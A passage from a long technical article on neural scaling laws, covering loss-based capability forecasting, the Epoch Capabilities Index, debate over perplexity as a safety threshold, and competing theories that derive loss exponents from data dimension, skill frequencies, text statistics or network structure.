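In a seemingly opposite result, also from 2025, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported that two models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have matching capabilities, even when they differ in size, architecture, training settings or tokenizer. Lourie and colleagues call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and rely on it in their method for small-scale experiments.

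The two findings are compatible because they concern different forecasts. Once somebody has tested one model with a loss of 2.0, the correspondence predicts what another model with that loss and the same data will be able to do. It can't predict what the first model to reach 1.8 will be able to do. A forecaster has to estimate that by extrapolating each task's scores to a lower loss than any model has reached, which worked for a minority of tasks in the 2025 review.

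The correspondence also depends on the data staying the same. Developers often change their data, and gains from reinforcement learning, such as o3's, don't show up in pretraining loss.

### Forecasting scores with a trained network

The usual way to predict a task score from loss is to fit an S-shaped logistic curve, which starts near the level of guessing and flattens at a ceiling. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained NeuNeu, a network of 19.5 million parameters, to make the forecast. They used 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks. For a new run, NeuNeu receives the task scores from the first 20% of training and the probability the model currently gives each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. It then forecasts the scores for the rest of the run.

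NeuNeu's forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, and the logistic curves' by 3.56. The table gives average errors on four tasks, in percentage points. The "Constant" column gives the errors from always predicting the average score from the training data.

| Task | Constant | Logistic curve | Network without loss | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions) | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
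| ARC-Easy (school science) | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

On MMLU and BoolQ, the logistic curve was hardly better than the constant, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss of each run. Even a perfect forecast of loss would therefore have helped very little on those two tasks. The network without loss, which used only earlier task scores, beat the logistic curve on nine of the ten tasks or task groups listed separately. Adding the average loss made its forecasts worse on eight of the ten, whereas adding the individual token probabilities improved them on all ten. Two models with the same average loss can do badly on quite different tokens, and that difference seems to help in forecasting task scores.

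The comparison somewhat favors NeuNeu because, unlike the logistic curves, it used the new run's early scores. Those scores probably account for most of its advantage. NeuNeu did generalize better to unfamiliar models of up to 12 billion parameters, on which the logistic curves' errors were about four times as large as on runs like those they were fitted to. It also correctly predicted which of two training configurations would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the curves.

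NeuNeu is still a phenomenological law, but it has millions of fitted constants and no readable formula. Its forecasts are also narrower than developers usually need, because it can only extrapolate a run that is already under way, by at most a factor of five in compute. It can't forecast a large model's performance from small ones before training starts.

### The calendar as a variable

A scaling law relates loss to quantities that a developer controls. A calendar trend uses the date as a proxy for the chips companies buy, the methods researchers find and the money investors supply. The trend continues only while these together keep growing as they did before.

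Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. Suppose that the compute used in the largest training runs also grows fourfold a year. Together, these changes are equivalent to a 24-fold increase in compute with unchanged methods, and better methods account for 56% of it on a logarithmic scale (ln 6/ln 24). If investment stalled and compute stopped growing, progress would slow to about 56% of its former rate, assuming that researchers could find better methods just as fast without more compute. Forecasters couldn't distinguish the two causes using a line fitted to dates, just as they couldn't separate Moore's law from Wright's using cost records.

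Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which is useful because models soon reach the top of any one test. Epoch built a similar index for mathematics by estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each question. The chance of a correct answer is then

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score follows from those two.

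OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, in September 2024. From then on, the best ECI score rose by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI puts the rate among non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. Extending that slower trend from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 gives about 144 for November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The faster trend, extended from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June 2026, gives about 168, which is also too low. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, likewise put the new score above the trend for reasoning models released before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

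A few months earlier, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had fitted eight curves to four measures of capability, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It tested them by hindcast, mainly comparing their forecasts over the following six months. On three measures, progress had sped up, and two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall. But several accelerating curves did almost as well on each measure, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. These three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, in which models get five attempts to write working code without other tools, showed no acceleration.

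Another of the measures was the time horizon, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October 2024. Reasoning models are the obvious explanation. They were released five months after the first of those dates, but dates estimated from a few dozen model releases are probably not precise to within months.

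In November 2026 METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Linford, 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*). METR thought most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If it is right, the rate of progress now depends partly on how capable the models already are, which a straight line fitted to past dates leaves out.

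An index can also rise without a matching rise in useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored an average of 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2 on those tasks, though their ECI scores are nearly equal.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

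Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.91 is a perplexity of about 2.5. A model with that perplexity is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for comparing developers' models and setting safety standards. Under his proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea.

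Pachocki linked some loss values to abilities. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test code and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. However, the mathematical results were an observation rather than a forecast, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The same objection applies to Pachocki's forecast for 0.68, which doesn't specify which abilities will appear.

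Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, was struck by how well loss still tracks models' apparent performance in practice. But capabilities can improve a lot while loss barely changes. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The ECI rose from 126 to 153 over that period.

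Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study, replied for Anthropic in December. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them:

- Loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower score (137 against 149).
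- Developers can move the number by changing the training mix or the format of the test.
- A limit on loss would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code. Kaplan considers only the slopes of the two curves comparable. Loss per token depends on the tokenizer too. If a new tokenizer puts five characters in each token instead of four, a model that predicts the text equally well has a 25% higher loss per token. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers worried that its published figures didn't correct for this.

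In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss would slow progress, using 19 reasoning models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. The fitted equation predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model. With loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best public-weight models were gaining 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of the progress would have continued without any fall in loss. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which partly answers the complaint that OpenAI's figures cover only code.

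Ivanov treats a halving of the pace as the most a limit could achieve, which seems right. The 6.9 points come from a period when developers were free to lower their loss. Under a limit, they would presumably shift money and researchers to reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects, and progress at constant loss could speed up. Companies might also keep their measured perplexity artificially high. Ivanov notes that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be arbitrarily capable.

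## Theories of why loss falls as a power law

Researchers have proposed several theories to derive the exponents of neural scaling laws instead of fitting them. Deriving a power law is fairly easy, and a harder test is to predict the right exponent from quantities measured without using the loss curve.

### Cells on a surface

A picture with 1,000 pixels is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, but realistic pictures occupy very little of that space. Many researchers think such data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) supposes that a network uses its parameters to divide this surface into cells and makes a simple approximation within each one.

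Let the surface have d dimensions and each cell have sides of length s. Covering the surface takes about s^(−d) cells, so a network with N parameters can manage cells with s ∝ N^(−1/d). If its output is constant within each cell, the error is proportional to s and the squared error to s². Many networks use units called ReLUs, which make the output a patchwork of straight pieces. A straight piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴, and

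L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

The loss of a language model has the same exponent, because small errors in its probabilities raise the loss in proportion to their squares.

Halving the sides of the cells therefore divides the excess loss by 16 and takes 2^d times as many parameters. That is 256 times as many for d = 8, where the exponent is 0.5, and about a million times as many for d = 20. This would explain why power laws hold over so many orders of magnitude, since a huge increase in parameters makes the cells only slightly smaller.

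Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, make a similar argument for training data. The distance from a new point to the nearest training example falls as D^(−1/d), so the loss again falls with an exponent proportional to 1/d. They distinguish this from the case of a small network with plenty of data, where the error due to the chance selection of examples falls as 1/D, whatever the data are. Language models have exponents well below 1, so the argument from distance is the relevant one.

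Sharma and Kaplan tested their formula on artificial data, where they could choose the dimension d. They created random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They measured d independently of the loss by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the activations of the student's last hidden layer. The median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2^(1/d), or 1.41 on a flat plane and 1.04 in 20 dimensions. The measured d was close to 4 divided by the fitted exponent throughout. When they trained on the error raised to a power p instead of the squared error, the exponent became 2p/d, as the theory predicts.

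Results on real images were mixed. The formula fitted small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, although overfitting made their exponent hard to measure. Bahri and colleagues also found that the exponent matched 4/d for artificial data, but the relation was less clear for real images. Merging the categories a classifier had to distinguish did not change its exponent, but adding noise to the images changed it a lot. One would expect both results if the exponent depends on the surface the images lie on.

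The theory's predictions are least accurate for language. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020 implies that d is about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a d of at least 90 in a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. They point out that 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent, because a network can learn a function with simple structure faster. In one experiment they added two unrelated functions, one with three inputs and one with six, and the exponent depended on the larger function's dimension of six, not the total of nine.

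This saves the theory, but the theory then predicts little about language. The exponent of 0.076 also came from a fit without a floor. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 would require d to be about 11.5, which is much farther from 90. It is also unclear which d to use, since tokens from a single passage of text gave a value of about 7.

Bahri and colleagues also derived the exponent a second way, for very wide networks, which behave like simpler linear models. They ranked independent patterns in the data by importance. If the importance of the i-th pattern is proportional to i^(−(1+a)), and D examples are roughly enough to learn the first D patterns, the remaining patterns contribute a loss proportional to D^(−a). Data on a smooth d-dimensional surface produces such a ranking, with the exponent a proportional to 1/d, but many other things could produce one too.

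### The tail of rare skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta. One such skill might be continuing a numbered list. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first.

Suppose that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), where a is positive, and that lacking any skill costs the same amount each time. Once a model has learned the first n skills, its excess loss is proportional to the total frequency of the others:

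1/(n+1)^(1+a) + 1/(n+2)^(1+a) + … ≈ n^(−a)/a

The exponent for N or D then depends on how n grows. For model size, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) states the assumption that every skill takes up the same amount of capacity. Then n ∝ N, and the loss falls as N^(−a).

Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) explains scaling with data by assuming that a learner masters a skill after seeing it once. In D examples, the skill of rank n appears about D·n^(−(1+a)) times. The learner therefore masters skills up to roughly the rank where this count is one, which gives n ∝ D^(1/(1+a)), and the loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). If a is 0.5, cutting the excess loss to a tenth requires 100 times as many skills. That takes 100 times the parameters but 1,000 times the data, because the additional skills are rarer. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exponent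 stays the same if a model has to see each skill m times instead of once.

The power law in the loss depends on the power law in the skill frequencies. If K skills are equally common, the share still unlearned after D examples is e^(−D/K), which falls much faster than a power law once D exceeds K, according to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026). Zhao and Ren add that with any finite list of skills, the unlearned share eventually falls much faster than a power law too, because by then even the rarest skill has probably appeared.

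The theory is attractive partly because it allows abilities to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. A model learns each skill all at once, but the loss averages over many skills.

Michaud and colleagues looked for the predicted frequencies in language models. They used gradients, which show how each prediction would change the model's parameters, to automatically group predictions that seemed to rely on the same skill. The frequencies of the groups roughly followed a power law that matched the models' scaling exponent, though the researchers call this result tentative. However, Barkeshli and colleagues point out that the exponent came from a fit without a floor. When they refitted losses from Pythia, a public family of language models, adding the floor changed the exponent by a factor of almost two, so the skill frequencies may have matched the wrong exponent.

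The simplest version of the theory also fails a check we can make without information about skills. If the exponent for size is a, the exponent for data should be a/(1+a), which is always smaller. The refitted Chinchilla exponent for size is 0.348, so the exponent for data should be 0.258, but the fitted value is 0.366. Zou and colleagues let the number of skills grow as N^γ, with γ at most 1, so it can grow more slowly than N. A γ of about 0.6 would reconcile the two Chinchilla exponents. But unless somebody can measure γ separately, it is one more fitted constant, and two constants can always match two exponents.

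Learning a skill from one example is also a strong assumption. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) considers data generated by several levels of hidden rules, somewhat like a grammar. A learner can infer a rule only after seeing enough examples to distinguish real correlations from coincidences. The next theory depends on the same requirement, but replaces skills with statistics that researchers can measure in ordinary text.

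### Exponents from the statistics of text

According to Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, more training data mainly helps a language model by letting it use tokens from further back. Their theory needs two measurements:

- The uncertainty about the next token falls as a predictor sees more of the preceding text. If H(n) is the uncertainty that remains when an ideal predictor knows the last n tokens, then H(n) − H(∞) ∝ n^(−γ).
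- Tokens that are farther apart are less strongly correlated. The strength of the correlation at a distance of n tokens is proportional to n^(−β). (These are not the γ of the skills theory or the β of the Chinchilla formula.)

A model has to learn the correlations from its training text. In a sample of D tokens, chance produces apparent correlations with a typical size proportional to 1/√D. A real correlation stands out only if n^(−β) is larger than that, so the farthest useful distance n* grows as D^(1/(2β)). If the model makes good use of everything within that distance and nothing beyond it, its loss is about H(n*), and

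L − H(∞) ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (uncertainty) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (correlation) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent for data, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

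For TinyStories, ten times as much data should extend the useful distance 3.7-fold and cut the excess loss by 35%.

They could find β by counting pairs of tokens, but counting doesn't work for γ because almost every long sequence of tokens is unique. To find γ, they trained a language model on as much of the text as possible and recorded how its loss fell as the number of preceding tokens grew. The prediction therefore requires one well-trained model, but models with quite different architectures gave similar values of γ, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

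To test the predictions, they trained transformers from scratch on increasing amounts of each text. The measured exponents matched the predicted ones within error for all eight points on the WikiText curve. For TinyStories, they matched when the fit included up to the first 10 of 12 points.

Two exponents could agree by luck, so a second test of the mechanism is more persuasive. Cagnetta and colleagues plotted a separate loss curve for each number n of preceding tokens. The theory predicts that multiplying the loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) will make these curves coincide, and they very nearly did. The exception was one kind of transformer on TinyStories, whose curves lined up better with a β between 0.6 and 0.7.

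The theory also assumes that models learn to use nearby tokens quickly, so that their loss is limited by how far back they can use context. For predictions from up to 12 tokens, the loss did approach its limit faster than D^(−0.185). Shallow networks would probably learn too slowly for the formula to apply.

This theory comes closest to supplying what Simon and colleagues found missing, a prediction of an exponent from something other than the loss curve. But the useful distance in these experiments never exceeded a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while commercial developers train on trillions of tokens and let models read more than 100,000 at once. In WikiText, the correlations stop following a single power law at a distance of about 32 tokens, and the prediction uses the slope for shorter distances. The theory therefore implies that the loss exponent should change once models can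 use text beyond that point. It also predicts an exponent only for data, not for model size.

### Fixed exponents from the network itself

Physicists group systems into universality classes, whose members differ in detail but share the same exponents. A fluid at its critical point and certain magnets, for example, belong to the same class. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures form a class in this sense, with exponents that depend on the text. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose a much broader class, in which today's language models have the same exponents across a wide range of data and designs. Changing the data or the architecture would then alter only the coefficients in

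L = E + c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

where τ is training time (the sum of the learning rates over all steps), m is the network's width and ℓ is its number of layers.

Liu and Gore attribute the first exponent to the softmax, which turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To give one token a probability close to 1, the model must push that token's score far above the rest, but the training signal weakens as the probability rises. An exponent of one third means that the excess loss falls at a rate proportional to its fourth power, so halving the excess makes further progress 16 times slower. Liu and Gore argue that this happens whenever the correct distribution is sharply peaked, whatever its other details.

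The width term comes from superposition. A network of width m represents each token as a list of m numbers and each feature it detects as a direction in that m-dimensional space. Language models appear to represent many more than m features. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another, so the features overlap and interfere slightly. The squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference.

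For depth, Liu and Gore cite evidence that most layers make small, similar corrections. If ℓ layers make independent errors of about the same size, averaging them makes the squared error proportional to 1/ℓ, an exponent of 1. Layers that followed a smooth path in small steps would instead give an exponent of 3, but Liu and Gore find that averaging agrees better with real models.

The last two terms give an exponent for model size. A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed N, loss is lowest when m/ℓ = c₂/(2c₃), a ratio that doesn't depend on size. Width and depth therefore both grow as N^(1/3), and both terms fall as N^(−1/3). Training time is roughly proportional to D when every step uses new text, so the training-time term falls as D^(−1/3). Because the exponents for size and data are equal, the best model size grows as C^(1/2) and the excess loss falls as C^(−1/6).

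| Exponent | Liu and Gore | Refitted Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.333 | 0.348 |
| Training tokens | 0.333 | 0.366 |
| Compute | 0.167 | 0.178 |

These are close, and they come from a theory that uses no measurements of the data at all.

Liu and Gore compared their formula with three families of models:

- **Pythia.** The eight models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When the authors let the exponent for time vary, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37 in the four models they checked. The evidence on width and depth is weaker, since they had to estimate three constants from the six largest models.
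- **Chinchilla.** The reconstructed runs cover more shapes, and their losses agreed with all three terms after the authors excluded runs with too little data. The best ratio of width to depth was about 64. Any ratio from 20 to 180 raised the excess loss by less than 5%, which fits the finding of Kaplan and colleagues that a network's shape matters little.
- **Farseer.** Width is proportional to depth in all of these models, so they can test only the combined exponent for size and the one for data. Both agreed with one third.

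A good fit with fixed exponents doesn't rule out other values, since the floor can compensate. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size and got data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. There is also reason for some caution about the Farseer result, because the *Skaling* formula, which lets size and data interact, extrapolated much better to held-out runs from the same set. Liu and Gore expect such interactions to be minor corrections in large, well-trained models.

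Their exponent for data is also about twice as large as the ones that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted and measured. Liu and Gore suggest that both exponents may be right, at different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads its probability over many tokens, the softmax has less effect, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions sharpen and the loss follows the steeper law. If so, a single loss curve should get steeper as training continues, which is easy to check in principle.

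Cagnetta and colleagues did not subtract a floor from the loss when they rescaled their curves. This may have lowered their exponents, which could explain part of the gap. Their prediction could then match their measurements without either being comparable with exponents from the Chinchilla formula.

### Power laws from random walks

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether power laws in the loss require power laws in the data. They built a random graph of 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links, in which every pair of nodes had the same chance of being linked. To generate text, they moved repeatedly from the current node to a randomly chosen neighbour and recorded the sequence of nodes. They then trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node.

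Nothing in these sequences follows a power law. Most nodes have close to 13 neighbours, and the correlation between two positions in a walk falls exponentially with the distance between them. The loss above a floor still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data.

They then repeated the experiment with more realistic data, including text from a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the previous one. The team also trained one- and two-layer transformers on web text and used them to generate text of intermediate complexity.

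| Training data | Exponent for size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random walks, about 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Text from a bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The random-walk results count most against the claim that a power law must come from rare skills. Every step between linked nodes is equally common in the long run, so there is no tail of rare steps. If a model learned each step the first time it appeared, the loss would fall exponentially. If it estimated the probabilities by counting, the excess loss would fall as 1/D. The measured exponent of 0.75 matches neither prediction.

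The theory based on text statistics makes no prediction here. The current node contains all the useful information about the next one, so longer contexts don't reduce the uncertainty, and γ and β have no values. Barkeshli and colleagues also think the argument about cells on a surface doesn't apply, because the nodes are separate items with no obvious surface connecting them. That objection is a little weaker, because a network might itself arrange the nodes on a surface.

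These results show that none of the three mechanisms is necessary for a power law. The mechanisms may still operate in language, where skills probably have very unequal frequencies and correlations fall slowly with distance. The results also leave open the possibility that power laws develop in a network's internal activity even when its data contain none.

The random-walk results support Liu and Gore's theory, which needs no power law in the data. The other rows of the table support it less. The experiments on the last four data sets used the same vocabulary and the same kind of two-layer network, yet the exponent for size fell by half between bigram text and web text. If loss were inversely proportional to width, the exponent should have been roughly the same for all four. The exponent for data varied less, but it was above one third throughout. Liu and Gore could reply that bigram text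 is too unpredictable to count as sharply peaked, but they would then need to say how peaked a distribution has to be.

The training method also affects the exponents. Two-layer transformers trained on web text had an exponent for size of about 0.35 with standard settings and 0.50 with a scheme that adjusts initial weights and learning rates to the network's width. Batch size and context length also differed between the two experiments, so the scheme may not explain the whole change. A theory that derives the exponent from the data alone cannot explain an effect of the training method.

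Barkeshli and colleagues report that their results on random graphs depended on a careful search for the best learning rate, and that most of their fitted exponents changed with the range of data they included. They suggest that finding the ideal training method for each model size N might remove the power law in N. Small networks can often represent a good solution that training fails to find, so the curve may partly reflect how much easier large networks are to train.

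## Whether the theories improve scaling forecasts

A forecaster who fits L = E + A·x^(−b) has to estimate three constants from the same noisy points. A theory that fixed the exponent b in advance would leave only two to estimate, which could make the forecast much more accurate. The earlier example used the law L = 1 + 2x^(−0.3), with three measurements between x = 100 and x = 1,000. The true value at x = 1,000,000 was 1.03, but the forecast moved to 0.90 or 1.12 when the last measurement was 1% too low or too high. With b fixed at 0.3, the same error moves the forecast only to 1.01 or 1.05.

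The exponent has to be right, though. Current theories of how loss falls with training data include two different values for the exponent b, one third and 0.185. With perfect measurements, fixing b at one third gives a forecast of 1.06, while fixing it at 0.185 gives 0.91, which is below the floor.

### What each theory offers

| Theory | What sets the exponent | Where the law should bend | Effect of a new corpus |
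|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on a surface | Dimension of the data | Where cells get finer than the spacing of the data | New exponent |
| Rare skills | Frequencies of the skills | Where the list of skills runs out | New exponent |
| Text statistics | Decay of uncertainty (γ) and correlation (β) | Where β changes, or the context is too short | New exponent |
| Fixed exponents | Softmax, width and depth | Early in training, before predictions sharpen | New coefficients only |

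In principle, the text-statistics theory of Cagnetta and colleagues offers forecasters the most. Measuring β only requires counting pairs of tokens, so a forecaster could count pairs at longer distances and see in advance where the loss curve should change slope. The theory also implies that the power law is limited by the context length, the number of preceding tokens a model can read. Once the useful distance approaches the context length, the loss should fall more slowly than the law predicts. Quadrupling the useful distance takes 4^(2β) times as much text, or about 11.5 times for TinyStories, so a model with four times the context length should follow the law for about 11.5 times as much data.

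The theory saves only part of the compute, because finding γ requires a model trained on as much of the text as possible. If a researcher instead measured the loss curve directly, doubling the data set each time, all the smaller runs together would take about as much compute as the largest one. The theory therefore saves roughly half, plus whatever tuning the smaller runs would have needed.

Liu and Gore fix the exponents, but the coefficients and the floor still have to be fitted. In their formula, the best number of tokens per parameter is (c_D/c_N)³, where c_D and c_N are the coefficients of the data and size terms. A 10% error in c_D/c_N therefore changes the recommended number by about a third. They also derive a check that requires no knowledge of the data. In a compute-optimal model of the best shape, limited data, width and depth should contribute to the excess loss in the ratio 3:2:1.

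### Do the exponents describe the same thing?

| Exponent for data | Excess left after 10 times the data | After 100 times | Data needed to halve the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.141 (text statistics, WikiText) | 72% | 52% | 136 times |
| 0.185 (text statistics, TinyStories) | 65% | 43% | 42 times |
| 1/3 (fixed exponents, any corpus) | 46% | 22% | 8 times |

A developer deciding whether to buy more text would want to know which row applies, but the exponents describe somewhat different quantities. Liu and Gore's D counts tokens in a single pass, so it also measures how long the model trains. Cagnetta and colleagues counted unique tokens and trained their models on them repeatedly, trying between 8 and 64 passes to find the lowest loss.

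Another difference is that Liu and Gore subtract a fitted irreducible loss, while Cagnetta and colleagues measured the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes. If the excess above the irreducible loss falls with an exponent of one third, the slope of the total loss is one third multiplied by the excess's share of the total. The measured slope would therefore be 0.141 where the excess is 42% of the total.

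In that case the measured slope should flatten as the excess shrinks, and on TinyStories it did. The 95% interval for the exponent was 0.177 to 0.195 over the first five points and 0.149 to 0.175 over all twelve. On WikiText the interval rose slightly, from 0.132 to 0.155 over five points to 0.147 to 0.161 over all eight. Cagnetta and colleagues expected some flattening anyway because of the limited context length, so the intervals are not decisive. Their code and data are public, so refitting the curves with a floor would be an easy first check, although eight or twelve points may not determine the floor very well.

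### Reused text and a new corpus

The theories differ more clearly on what happens when a developer runs out of new text. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, the amount of unique text determines which correlations a model can distinguish from chance. Repeating the text doesn't change this, so further passes shouldn't help once the model has learned those correlations. Liu and Gore think pretraining may instead be limited by the number of training steps. If so, more steps should lower the loss even on repeated text, provided the text is varied enough.

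With an exponent of one third and a constant learning rate, four passes would cut the part of the loss due to training time to 63% of its single-pass value, and forty passes would cut it to 29%. Under Muennighoff's formula for repeated text, the same exponent gives 65% and 41%. So the number of steps explains the effect of the first few passes well, but not that of later ones. This mismatch isn't decisive, because the formula describes one training recipe and Liu and Gore don't specify how much text is "enough".

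If the exponent comes from the data, a new corpus should change it. The blog post *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars Not Ourselves* (2025) defends a version of this view for any sufficiently expressive network. Like Bahri and colleagues' argument about very wide networks, it relies on the importance of patterns in the data following a power law. Artificial data with other statistics can give quite different scaling laws. The author is "pretty uncertain" about the model, but a follow-up, *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), keeps the main claim. In Liu and Gore's theory, a new corpus changes only the coefficients.

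Hoffmann and colleagues' similar results on web text and code do not establish that the loss exponents are fixed, because the exponent they compared, for the best model size, depends only on the ratio of the two loss exponents. It would be 0.5 whether both loss exponents were 0.15 or both were one third.

Single-pass training can't separate the theories, because unique text and training steps grow together, much as time and cumulative production do in the records behind Moore's and Wright's laws. An experiment would have to vary them independently. Artificial text would be best, since its floor can be calculated exactly and the researcher can choose γ and β. The next token should usually be easy to predict, or Liu and Gore could object that their theory doesn't apply. With models large enough that size hardly limits the loss, the predictions would be:

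| Change | Excess left, text statistics | Excess left, fixed exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as much new text, with γ/(2β) = 0.15 | 35% | 10% |
| 1,000 times as much new text, with γ/(2β) = 0.30 | 13% | 10% |
| 8 times as many passes over the same, already varied text | nearly all | 50% |

Even fairly noisy measurements should be enough to decide the first row. The last row is harder to interpret because a model can overfit repeated text for reasons that neither theory includes.

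### Agreement with known curves

Liu and Gore note that their exponent of one third is close to both published Chinchilla exponents for data, 0.28 and 0.37. But those two exponents imply that 52% and 43% of the excess loss remains after a tenfold increase in data, so matching both this loosely is an easy test. The 0.28 also came from the fit that stopped too early. Simon and colleagues, by contrast, think the measured exponents do not look like simple fractions.

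Theorists usually knew the exponents for language before they derived them, so they could adjust, even unintentionally, which dimension they measured or which runs they excluded as undertrained until the numbers agreed. All four theories produce a power law, so the shape of the curve does little to distinguish them.

The exponent that Cagnetta and colleagues calculated from γ and β comes closest to a prediction made before its test. Their formula has no constant fitted to the loss curve. But they measured γ, β and the loss curve in the same study, and they had to choose which distances to include. For WikiText, the central estimate of γ rests on three points and that of β on six. The resulting prediction is also rather imprecise.

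Liu and Gore predict that two designs outside their fits, mixture-of-experts models and looped transformers (which run the text through the same layers several times), should keep the same three exponents but have different coefficients, especially for depth. A clear failure of this prediction would count against the theory. However, Liu and Gore say that nobody yet knows what separates one universality class from another, so they could assign a design with a different exponent to another class. Cagnetta and colleagues also leave open which architectures share their exponents.

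Meanwhile, OpenAI and Marin forecast the losses of their large runs with fitted exponents.

### Settings that transfer from small models

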